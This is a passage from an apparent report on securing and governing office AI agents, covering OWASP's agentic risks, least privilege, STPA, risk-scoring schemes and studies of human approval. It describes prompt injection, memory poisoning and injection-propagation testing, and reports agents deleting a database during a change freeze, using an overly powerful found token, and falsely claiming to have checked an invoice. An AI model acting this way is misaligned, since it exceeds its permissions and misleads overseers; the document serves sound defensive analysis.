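### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025, which it says more than 100 experts helped develop (OWASP, 2025). The table summarizes the ten entries. The last column adds examples of similar failures that can happen without an attacker.

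| Entry | What happens | A similar failure with no attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | The agent misunderstands a vague request |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | It deletes current vendors when asked to remove old ones |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it shouldn't have | It uses a powerful token it found in a file |
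| Supply chain | Someone tampers with a tool or component | An honest update changes what a tool does |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an attacker supplied or influenced | It writes a faulty script and runs it |
| Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false information for later use | The agent saves its own mistake and relies on it |
| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges or alters a message | One agent sends a price in dollars and another reads it as euros |
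| Cascading failures | One error or attack spreads from agent to agent | A stock-counting error leads to an unnecessary order |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | The agent wrongly reports that it has checked an invoice |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | It deletes a database during a freeze on changes |

Most of OWASP's own definitions assume an attacker. The clearest exception is cascading failures, which Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines as starting from either a fault or a malicious event. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project, also uses the Replit agent that deleted a database as the example of a rogue agent, although the definition mentions only "compromised or malicious" agents and nobody had attacked this one. A company that uses OWASP's list as a checklist should therefore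 consider how each risk could arise both with and without an attacker.

The OWASP list doesn't show how common these failures are. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) link most entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* to real cases and call them "the lived experience" of early adopters. But the case they cite for goal hijack is EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot that *The Agent Incident Registry* lists as demonstrated, not as realized harm.

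### Least privilege and zero trust

Least privilege means an actor gets only the access its task needs. Under zero trust, a system checks who is asking and what they may do on every request, even if the request comes from inside the company and an earlier one passed.

Companies usually set employees' access by role and change it when someone changes roles, but an agent may need different access for each task. Suppose the procurement agent's company has 4,000 contracts, and the agent handles 20 tasks a day that involve two contracts each. An attacker who takes over the agent for a day can alter all 4,000 contracts if the agent has permanent access to them, but at most 40, or 1%, if it has access only to the two contracts in its current task. This benefit disappears if the agent can create its own tasks, because the attacker could then have it open a task for every contract.

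The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate zero trust with the support agent from their design category. The company gives the agent and its outside scheduling tool broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. An attacker who compromises the tool can use the old approvals to manage customers' accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking each request at a central point, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and keeping agents from changing their own permissions. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, which would have stopped the update agent in their other scenario from erasing the firewall records.

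Zero trust can fail to stop an agent misled by hidden text, because the agent still passes checks of its identity and permissions. Sotiropoulos points out that Copilot leaked data in the EchoLeak attack by using the victim's own permissions, and concludes that zero trust still matters but isn't enough alone. As in the subscription example, the check also needs to take the task into account.

According to Wallsten and Lam, respondents including the security company CrowdStrike and the AI company Perplexity told NIST that agents need at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Cognition, which makes coding agents, went further and recommended giving each agent its own virtual machine. Containers are more common, but they share the core of the operating system with other programs, so an agent that breaks out of its container could reach those programs.

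Although least privilege is one of the oldest ideas in computer security, companies don't always apply it to agents. M3AAWG, an industry group whose members include internet and email providers, told NIST that it was seeing deployments that gave agents "far too much access" with too little containment. Narrow access takes work to set up, and it makes agents ask for help more often. An association of app developers also warned NIST against writing guidance that only very large companies could follow.

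### Vulnerability scores

Security teams often have more flaws than they have time to fix, so they rank them. The usual tool is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists some of the questions behind the score, such as what privileges an attacker needs and whether the attack requires a user to do anything. Analysts also rate the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, both for the flawed system and for other systems the attack can reach.

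CVSS works normally for a flaw in one of the agent's components. For example, analysts can score a bug that lets a stranger run commands on a currency converter, whether an agent or a person uses the converter. But the bug gets the same basic score in a company whose procurement agent relies on the converter as in one where employees use it to plan holidays, even though it is much more dangerous in the first. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, explains that the basic score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to measure risk. Version 4 of CVSS has additional ratings for current threats and for the company's own circumstances, but only the company can supply them.

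Khlaaf argues that CVSS and DREAD, another scoring scheme, produce subjective scores and rate individual vulnerabilities instead of examining the design of the whole system. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, make a similar argument in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They consider CVSS "perfectly suitable" for ordinary vulnerabilities but "no longer sufficient" for judging harm to users. In their example, untrusted data enters through one tool and causes harm elsewhere in the system.

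This example slightly understates what CVSS covers, since version 4 includes effects on other systems. A stronger objection is that CVSS can only score vulnerabilities. When an agent renews a subscription that nobody asked it to renew, every component may have worked as designed. An analyst could call the agent's ability to sign contracts a vulnerability, but would then have to rate how hard it is for an attacker to exploit, even though no attacker was involved.

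### Harm with valid credentials and no attacker

The main objection to relying on cybersecurity is that, as Khlaaf puts it, security aims to protect a system from its surroundings, while safety aims to protect the surroundings from the system. The agent that harassed customers to stop them from canceling had valid credentials, and nobody had broken in, so a security team could have found nothing wrong with the company's systems. Khlaaf was writing in 2023 about AI systems in general, but the argument is stronger for agents because they can do more to their surroundings.

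Wallsten and Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. A company with a similar definition might have a well-rehearsed response to a stolen password but none for an agent that uses its own password to delete the wrong records. The electronic-signature company Docusign gave NIST the example of an agent that completes a $1 million renewal without any checkpoint.

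Security and safety overlap somewhat, however. Security teams also protect data from accidents, which is one reason they keep backups. NIST's request for comments covered models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten data or systems by pursuing the wrong objective.

More importantly, access limits work regardless of why an agent does something wrong, whether it is confused, reckless or under an attacker's control. PocketOS's coding agent could not have deleted the production database if the token it found had worked only for managing web addresses, as its owner believed it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that lapses in managing privileges can turn the effect of a buggy agent "from minor to catastrophic".

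Suppose the procurement agent confuses two vendors with similar names once in every 1,000 tasks. Least privilege can block the resulting edits, though it doesn't make the confusion less frequent. If the agent's token covers only the vendor in the current task, its attempt to edit the other vendor's contract fails, and the company gets an error message instead of a bad contract. This works only if whoever assigned the task chose the right vendor. If the agent also chooses the vendor and picks the wrong one, its token will cover that vendor and the edit will go through.

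Access limits also can't prevent harm that an agent does with the access its job requires. Doshi and colleagues describe an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. It couldn't do this job without access to the calendar and email. A hiring agent needs to read applications and reject some of them, and it can discriminate against older applicants with that access alone. To find such harms in advance, a company needs a method that starts from the harm instead of the attacker.

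### How System-Theoretic Process Analysis works

The agencies recommend one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to another kind of AI system, explains that STPA treats an accident as a failure to control a system adequately, instead of a chain of broken parts. It has five steps:

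1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe, and when.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.
5. Write constraints that would prevent it.

A hazard here is a system state that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that analysts can get their first constraints by inverting the hazards. For example, if the hazard is that the agent can pay an unverified account, the constraint is that the agent must not be able to pay one.

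In the third step, analysts consider four ways an action can be unsafe. The controller can fail to take a needed action, take a harmful one, take an action at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. All four can happen even when every component works as designed, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives as a reason for using STPA.

### STPA applied to the procurement agent

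The agencies tell the story of their procurement agent but don't analyze it with STPA, so the following analysis is an illustration with some details added.

The company might want to prevent four losses: paying money it doesn't owe, being bound by terms it never agreed to, revealing one vendor's prices to another, and leaving a supplier unpaid. The last of these falls mainly on someone outside the company. Each loss has a matching hazard:

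| Loss | Hazard |
| --- | --- |
| The company pays money it doesn't owe | An approved payment has no matching delivery, or goes to an unverified account |
| The company is bound by terms it never agreed to | The agent can accept or change terms without a manager's decision |
| A vendor learns a competitor's prices | The agent has one vendor's prices in its prompt while it writes to another |
| A supplier goes unpaid | A valid invoice is waiting and nobody is responsible for it |

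The next step is to draw the control loop. In this system, people control the agent, and the agent in turn controls payments and contracts:

| Controller | What it controls | Its feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance manager | The agent's tasks, limits and permissions | Activity logs and the company's accounts |
| Procurement agent | Payment approvals, contract changes and messages to vendors | Invoices, delivery records, replies from vendors and results from tools |
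| Payment system | Transfers from the company's bank account | The agent's approvals and the record of vendors' bank details |

The problem in the agencies' story was that the manager reviewed the agent's permissions only once, when the company deployed the agent, so nobody corrected them later. The manager could still have revoked the permissions during the attack, but had no reason to because the logs looked normal.

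The agent's most consequential action is approving a payment, and it can be unsafe in all four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The agent doesn't approve a payment when it should | A small supplier has delivered the goods, but its invoice stays in a queue |
| The agent approves a payment when it shouldn't | The money goes to a fraudster's bank account |
| The agent approves a payment too early | It pays before the delivery record arrives, and the goods never come |
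| An approval lasts too long | Monthly payments continue after the contract has ended |

For each unsafe action, the analysts then ask why it might happen. The agent might approve a payment to the wrong account because a compromised tool reported that the account was genuine. It might also do so because it confused two branches of the same vendor, relied on another agent that never checked, or read the bank details just before someone corrected them. Only the compromised tool requires an attacker, but one constraint deals with all four causes. The payment system must refuse to pay an account unless an employee has confirmed it for that vendor, in a record that neither the agent nor its tools can change.

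Constraints like this need to be precise enough for software to enforce. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four types, which could work as follows for the procurement agent:

| Type of rule | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Block | The payment system refuses payments to unconfirmed accounts and payments after a contract's end date |
| Require | Every valid invoice gets a decision within five days or goes to a named employee |
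| Allow | The agent can pay up to $5,000 without asking if the order, delivery record and account all match |
| Confirm | A manager must approve any new contract or change of terms |

The manager also needs constraints. The agent's permissions could expire every 90 days unless the manager renews them, and the log could record which request and which tool led to each action. An attacker's use of the currency converter to change a contract might then stand out, because converting prices should not lead to contract changes.

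The threat model earlier in this section would have found the fraudster's account and the compromised tool. It would probably have missed the unpaid supplier and the payments that outlive their contract, since nobody attacks the company in either case. Companies still need threat modeling alongside STPA. STPA can show that a false tool result would be dangerous, but specialists who know how attackers work are more likely to realize how someone could produce one. Khlaaf suggests combining the two by doing the threat modeling inside a broader safety assessment. The agencies also mention a version of STPA for security and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

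### How far to trust an STPA analysis

STPA is a worst-case method. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it provides scenarios and damage but no probabilities, so a company still needs test results or records of use to decide which constraints are worth imposing. The analysis also depends on who takes part. If none of them thinks of suppliers, the list of losses will omit the unpaid invoice. Because the analysis describes one particular system, the team has to revisit it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

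There is also little evidence so far on how well STPA works for office agents. Doshi and colleagues built a mathematical model of their calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found ways for private information to leak when there were no rules, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than a batch of successful tests, but it applies to a model of an agent with three tools, and the team still planned to build enforcement software for real agents. The result also assumes that every piece of data has a correct label, since the rules will let the medical appointment through if someone labels it as public.

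STPA takes a lot of skilled work, so companies may be tempted to have an AI model do it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds new hazards, such as a tampered system description that changes the analysis, or a report that is emailed before anyone has corrected its errors. A company could reasonably use a model to suggest losses and unsafe actions, but people who know the business should decide which ones matter.

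### Which methods transfer to agents

Some security methods need almost no change, while others leave out whole kinds of harm:

| Method | What has to change for agents | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation and short-lived credentials | Almost nothing | Harm done inside the isolated area or during the task |
| Least privilege | Access follows the task instead of the role | Harm done with access the job requires |
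| Zero trust | Each check also considers the purpose of the task | Bad decisions that fit the task |
| Threat modeling | Any text the agent reads counts as a way in, and analysts consider combinations of tools | Harm with no attacker |
| CVSS | Nothing for flaws in components, but the company has to add its own circumstances | Harm with no flaw to score |
| Incident response | An incident includes harm by an authorized agent | Harm that nobody notices |
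| Monitoring | Logs connect each action to the request and tool behind it | Harm that looks like normal work |

Monitoring may need the most work. The agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can watch them, and that their logs are long, repetitive and hard to search. Many security tools look for unusual behavior, so they can help when a procurement agent suddenly opens 500 contracts in an hour. They help much less when a hiring agent has discriminated against older applicants since its first day, because rejecting those applicants isn't unusual for that agent.

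## How companies score and classify agents

A company with more than 150 agents is unlikely to have time to run STPA on each one. It needs a quicker way to decide which agents to examine closely, and researchers have proposed several scoring schemes. ARC sorts whole agents into tiers, and AURA scores single actions. NVIDIA's method attacks an agent and measures how far the damage spreads, while CENTRY re-estimates the risk as the agent works.

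### ARC's risk tiers

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe a questionnaire for agents that a company has built itself. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions, such as what it can do, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can undo its actions. The assessor also picks one of the five autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues proposed. The tier then determines the controls:

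| Tier | Main rule | Examples of controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (low) | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation and audit logs |
| 2 (medium) | The highest score is 2 | A kill switch and closer monitoring |
| 3 (high) | Any dimension scores 3, or the user can only observe | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, possibly board approval |

ARC also puts an agent in at least Tier 2 if its average score is 1.5 or more. This rule never changes the result, because an average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say the average helps to separate low risk from medium risk.

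The highest score largely determines an agent's tier, because Liu and colleagues don't want many harmless properties to offset one dangerous one. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. The drawback is that many agents end up in the top tier. Four of their seven example agents are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find this too strict, but argue that early warnings lead to better products. A more practical problem is that a company with 80 agents in Tier 3 still doesn't know which to examine first.

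One of the rubric's examples also appears to be scored incorrectly. An agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1 for action authority, which is the score for read-only or advisory systems. The score for full authority to execute transactions is 3, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Other assessors will probably make similar mistakes if even the rubric's own examples include one.

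### AURA's scores for single actions

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action instead of the whole agent, either before deployment or while the agent is running. A language model can choose the relevant dimensions and score each from 0 to 1, and people review the uncertain cases. In its simplest form, the overall score is a weighted average:

score = 100 × Σ (weight × dimension score) ÷ Σ weights

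The full version of the score first averages each dimension over the circumstances of the action, such as an untrusted website. With the sample thresholds, the software automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and sends those above 60 to a person.

In the paper's sample case, an agent is about to open an account for a user on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user's identity before opening the account. The consent dimension scores 0.80, but lower scores on other dimensions keep the total just under the threshold for sending the case to a person.

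Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge two problems with using a language model as the assessor. Models can respond differently to two wordings of the same thing, and a fully automated process can end up with a model checking its own grades, so they include human review.

### One agent under both schemes

Suppose a support agent reads customers' records and drafts replies, and an employee approves each reply before it goes out. The agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote in. These are plausible ARC scores:

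| Dimension | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 1 | An employee approves every reply |
| Decision scope | 1 | Each reply concerns one customer |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | Replies don't depend on each other |
| Action authority | 2 | It writes drafts |
| System reach | 2 | It uses the customer database and the email system |
| Blast radius | 1 | It sees one record at a time |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers the current conversation |
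| Reversibility | 2 | An employee can delete a draft but can't recall a sent reply |
| Control authority | 1 | It doesn't manage other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 or 3 | The records are confidential, and may count as regulated |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It doesn't combine records |
| Data egress paths | 1 | Drafts go only to an employee |

Data sensitivity alone determines the agent's tier. An assessor who considers names and addresses confidential puts the agent in Tier 2, while one who considers them regulated puts it in Tier 3. The two assessors could agree on the other 11 dimensions and still disagree about whether the agent needs outside validation.

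For AURA, the example below uses invented scores on the five dimensions from the paper's sample case:

| Dimension | Reading the record | Drafting the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Consent | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reversibility | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cascading impact | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Overall, equal weights** | **46** | **28** |
| **Overall, privacy counted twice** | **52** | **35** |

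With equal weights, the software would apply safeguards before the agent reads a record but approve the draft automatically. If someone decides that privacy should count twice as much, the draft needs safeguards too, even though the agent hasn't changed.

ARC could therefore require outside validation for an agent whose drafts AURA approves. The two results are mostly compatible, because ARC's tier sets how much scrutiny the agent gets before launch and AURA's score decides what happens to one action. AURA also has the advantage of separating reading from drafting, since approving the drafts doesn't limit what the agent reads. But a company that used only one scheme would treat this agent quite differently depending on which it picked.

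### How multiplying and averaging mislead

Scores like ARC's are ordinal, meaning they show an order but not the distance between steps. A 3 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is 1.5 times as bad, so arithmetic on these scores can give the wrong ranking.

Many companies multiply a likelihood score by a severity score. For example, a company might score a monthly likelihood of 0.1% to 1% as 2, 10% to 50% as 4, and anything higher as 5. It might score a loss of $1,000 to $10,000 as 2, $10,000 to $100,000 as 3, and more than $1 million as 5.

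| Scenario | Likelihood × severity | Expected monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% chance of losing $5,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | $3,000 |
| 30% chance of losing $50,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $15,000 |
| 0.5% chance of losing $4 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | $20,000 |

The $4 million scenario has the largest expected loss and by far the worst tail, but it ties for last place with a scenario that costs less than a sixth as much.

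An agent's rank can depend on the numbers chosen for the steps of a rating scale. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores 17 simulated agents, and its published results fit the formula 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T, where I, A and T are three ratings of each agent. A portfolio risk aggregator scores 31.8 and a capital reporter scores 29.0, partly because the aggregator has a 5 for A and the reporter has a 4. If the fourth step of the A scale were worth 4.5 instead of 4, the steps would stay in the same order, but the reporter would score 32.0 and rank above the aggregator.

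Averaging also dilutes a serious danger. On ARC's scale, an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s would average 1.17, the same as ARC's example of a code-autocomplete tool, which has two 2s and ten 1s. ARC's highest-score rule avoids both problems, because renumbering the steps doesn't change which is highest. AURA is more exposed to them, although it also measures how unevenly the risk is spread. That measure would be about 45 out of 100 for the drafted reply, which might prompt someone to look at privacy, but AURA's sample thresholds use only the average.

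The best remedy for the weaknesses of risk scores is to use real quantities where they exist. A company that knows a scenario has a 0.5% chance of costing $4 million gains nothing by converting those figures to a likelihood score of 2 and an impact score of 5, then multiplying them.

### NVIDIA's tests of components

Ghosh and colleagues treat a system's risk as made up of the risks in its parts, including effects that appear only when the parts work together. They measure these effects instead of asking an assessor to judge them. Testers insert attack text at one point in an agent's workflow and check how much of its effect remains at later points. If an attack fails, they can see which component stopped it.

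They tried this on NVIDIA's research assistant, which summarizes sources, refines the summary and writes a report. They ran 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each, five times per attack, for 2,310 runs. Each run received a score between 0 (the attack failed) and 1 (it fully succeeded) at three stages. The averages at the first and last were:

| Source of the attack | First summary | Final report |
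| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Retrieved documents or web pages | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The later stages removed more than half of the effect of planted text but did nothing about harmful requests from users. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed this difference. Averaging component scores is also a poor way to estimate system risk, because the same components can weaken one kind of attack and not another. The case study measures the system's result from the final report instead of calculating it from component scores.

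The output shows where an agent is weak, which is more useful to engineers than to someone deciding whether to approve the agent. The scores for planted text apply once the text has reached the agent, so they don't include the likelihood of that happening. The assistant could only search and write, and the tests covered attacks but not accidents.

### CENTRY's risk budgets

Banerjee and Raju designed CENTRY to monitor an agent from outside and keep updating its risk estimates. It attributes risk to three components (data, hardware and models) and compares each component's rating with a limit derived from that component's risk budget. If a rating exceeds its limit, the software changes the system's configuration, for example by cutting off a data source.

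In one invented example, a medical assistant normally gives cautious answers to 96% of questions about combining drugs, but then says flatly that no special monitoring is needed. The software infers that the data component is the likely cause and rates it 0.977, well above the limit of 0.3. It disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently. The forecast rating then falls to 0.02.

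The 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero. It doesn't measure how many patients might be harmed or how badly. Banerjee and Raju also point out that how surprising an answer is doesn't reliably indicate whether it is harmful.

For office agents, the choice of components is a bigger weakness. The basic version leaves out external tools and human oversight, though Banerjee and Raju say users can add them. The PocketOS deletion happened through a tool, with a token that had overly broad permissions, and none of the three components describes that well.

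### When a score goes out of date

Suppose the company treats its support agent's data as confidential, so the agent is in Tier 2. If a developer then lets the agent browse the web, its scores for system reach and data egress both rise to 3, and it belongs in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess after such changes, but the old score stays on file until somebody does.

A change of model is harder to account for, because none of ARC's 12 dimensions measures how reliable the model is. In BizAgentBench, the small model Qwen3.5-9B broke requirements far more often than Claude Opus 5 did. A company could replace one with the other, repeat the whole ARC assessment and get the same tier.

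AURA saves time by storing past scores and reusing them when the same action recurs. Reusing a score is risky if the tool behind the action has changed and the stored description doesn't include the tool's version. Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to a model, tool or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after completion. They address this by keeping the attack scenarios and rerunning them on each version, which takes more work than rereading a questionnaire but tests the new model.

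This problem should affect continual estimation least. But Banerjee and Raju's mathematical limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a change assumes that the new conditions are already known. A company whose vendor updates a model without notice wouldn't have that information.

### How far anyone has validated the schemes

A useful score should come out roughly the same whoever assigns it, and agents with worse scores should later cause more harm. There is very little evidence of either:

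| Scheme | Agreement on scores | Prediction of later incidents | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | None reported | None reported | Seven illustrative profiles |
| AURA | None reported | None reported | One sample case |
| NVIDIA's method | An AI judge matched people on 76.8% of 99 reports | None reported | 2,310 test runs on one agent |
| CENTRY | None reported | None reported | Proofs and an invented example |

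The judge in NVIDIA's study was within half a point of the human score 98% of the time, which is accurate enough to show the large drop for planted text. CENTRY's proofs are all conditional; one guarantees that risks will probably stay within budget, but only if the software's estimates of a breach are already accurate to within a known margin. Banerjee and Raju set out sensible tests of this kind of accuracy, such as deliberately degrading one component to see whether the right rating rises.

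Two other schemes differ in whether agreement between raters can be checked. For *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated agent platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, but nobody kept the individual ratings, so the panel's agreement cannot be calculated. The paper calls this a flaw to fix and also warns of a halo effect, where raters who like a product give it high marks for everything. *The CASE Framework* (2026) requires two assessors to work independently and count the kinds of control for which they have documents. This should improve agreement, but it measures whether a company has controls, not whether they work.

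A company can test how consistently its own scheme classifies agents by having two teams score the same agents separately. It should allow for agreement by chance, which is higher when a scheme puts most agents in one tier. If each team puts 16 of 20 agents in Tier 3 and the other four in Tier 2, they would agree on about 68% by chance. Agreement on 14 of the 20, or 70%, would then be almost no evidence that the scheme is consistent.

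Checking whether scores predict incidents is harder because an agent's tier affects how many incidents it causes. If Tier 3 agents get the strictest controls, they may cause fewer incidents than Tier 2 agents even though the scores were right. A better check would compare how many forbidden actions agents in each tier attempt per 1,000 tasks, including attempts that a control blocks.

### Setting a tolerance and making the decision

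None of these scores determines how much harm a company should accept. The company should decide that before it sees an agent's results, and the team that wants to launch the agent shouldn't decide it alone.

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, suggest starting with a risk register, which lists each thing the agent can do alongside the harm it could cause. For a medical agent, one entry links access to patient records with the danger of leaking a name in a summary. The company then tests the agent against each entry, and marks the actions that a person must approve, modify or deny every time. The company still has to attach limits to the entries. For the support agent, it might choose these:

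- No more than two replies a month may reveal another customer's details.
- No single failure may expose more than 100 customers before a person makes a decision.
- The agent may never open medical records.

Suppose the company tests an early version that can search all the records, and three of 3,000 test drafts include another customer's details. At that rate, 10,000 drafts a month would include ten such drafts. If reviewers catch 90% of them, one a month would reach a customer, which is within the limit. But three failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as about 0.26%, in which case 2.6 bad replies a month would reach customers. The company could approve the agent for only 5,000 drafts a month, which would lower that upper estimate to 1.3. It would also need to test whether reviewers catch 90% of the bad drafts.

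The decision could then follow a simple rule:

| Result | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Even the cautious estimate is within every limit | Approve |
| The agent exceeds a limit, but an enforceable restriction would fix that | Restrict it, then test it again |
| No workable restriction would bring the agent within the limits | Refuse |
| Nobody can estimate the likelihood | Approve only if software caps the worst outcome at an acceptable level |

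This version of the agent would also fail the second limit, since one hidden instruction might make it collect thousands of records. Restricting the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in would fix that and should also reduce wrong disclosures. If the company's database can't enforce this restriction, the company should refuse the agent, however good its average results are.

Each agent's limit should also come out of a total for the company, because twenty agents that may each cause two wrong disclosures a month could together cause 40. Banerjee and Raju note that a system can stay within its total budget while one component exceeds its own, because unused budget elsewhere offsets the excess. Similarly, if a company pooled its budgets for different harms, a month with few payment errors would leave room for more privacy breaches.

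Like the certificate Feng and colleagues proposed, the approval should lapse when the model or tools change. It should also lapse when the data or monthly volume changes.

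## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce harm

The support agent in the last example met its limit of two wrong disclosures a month only because the company assumed that reviewers would catch 90% of its bad drafts. In published experiments, people have caught a far smaller share of bad actions. Researchers have studied human approval more than any other ordinary safeguard. They have also tested some automated checks, but the case for spending limits, staged rollout and incident response rests almost entirely on recommendations and individual incidents.

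### How often people catch a bad action

Human approval can prevent any kind of harm, whether from a mistake or an attack, if the approver can recognize the problem from what is on the screen.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of manual approval. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real employees. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it was explaining why it had replaced it with an automated check. But even if real employees refused three times as often, they would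 still approve most of the dangerous commands.

People did better in a study that described everyday actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. Most of them allowed a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, and without that call the figure is 32%.

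Reviewing finished work is also difficult. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants fixed only 28 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the fix.

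### What better explanations change

An approval request often shows only the next step, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

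Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people on each:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
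| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organizing the facts better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than an employee would normally see, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

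These results make the company's 90% look optimistic. If its agent produces ten drafts a month that reveal another customer's details, reviewers who performed as people did in these studies would let through more than two:

| Source of the catch rate | Bad drafts caught | Wrong replies sent per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's assumption | 90% | 1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 76% | 2.4 |
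| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 5.5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 6.1 |
| Anthropic | 14% | 8.6 |

Spotting another customer's name in a draft may be easier than any of these tasks. The company can test this by planting some bad drafts among the real ones, as long as it ensures that the planted ones can't be sent.

A better display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record that an agent shows its user and tested the new version on 12 people (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than with the old version. In an earlier test of the old version, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items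 in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

The usual objection to approval, which Feng and colleagues raised, is that people stop reading the requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably safe. But the decline from 17% to 5% during the testers' sessions is hard to explain without carelessness.

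People also turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approvals can reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't treat them as evidence that employees trust the agent.

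The usual approach is to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this, along with having agents work in drafts and trial runs where possible. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar practice at OpenAI, where routine actions go ahead within a restricted environment and riskier ones stop for review.

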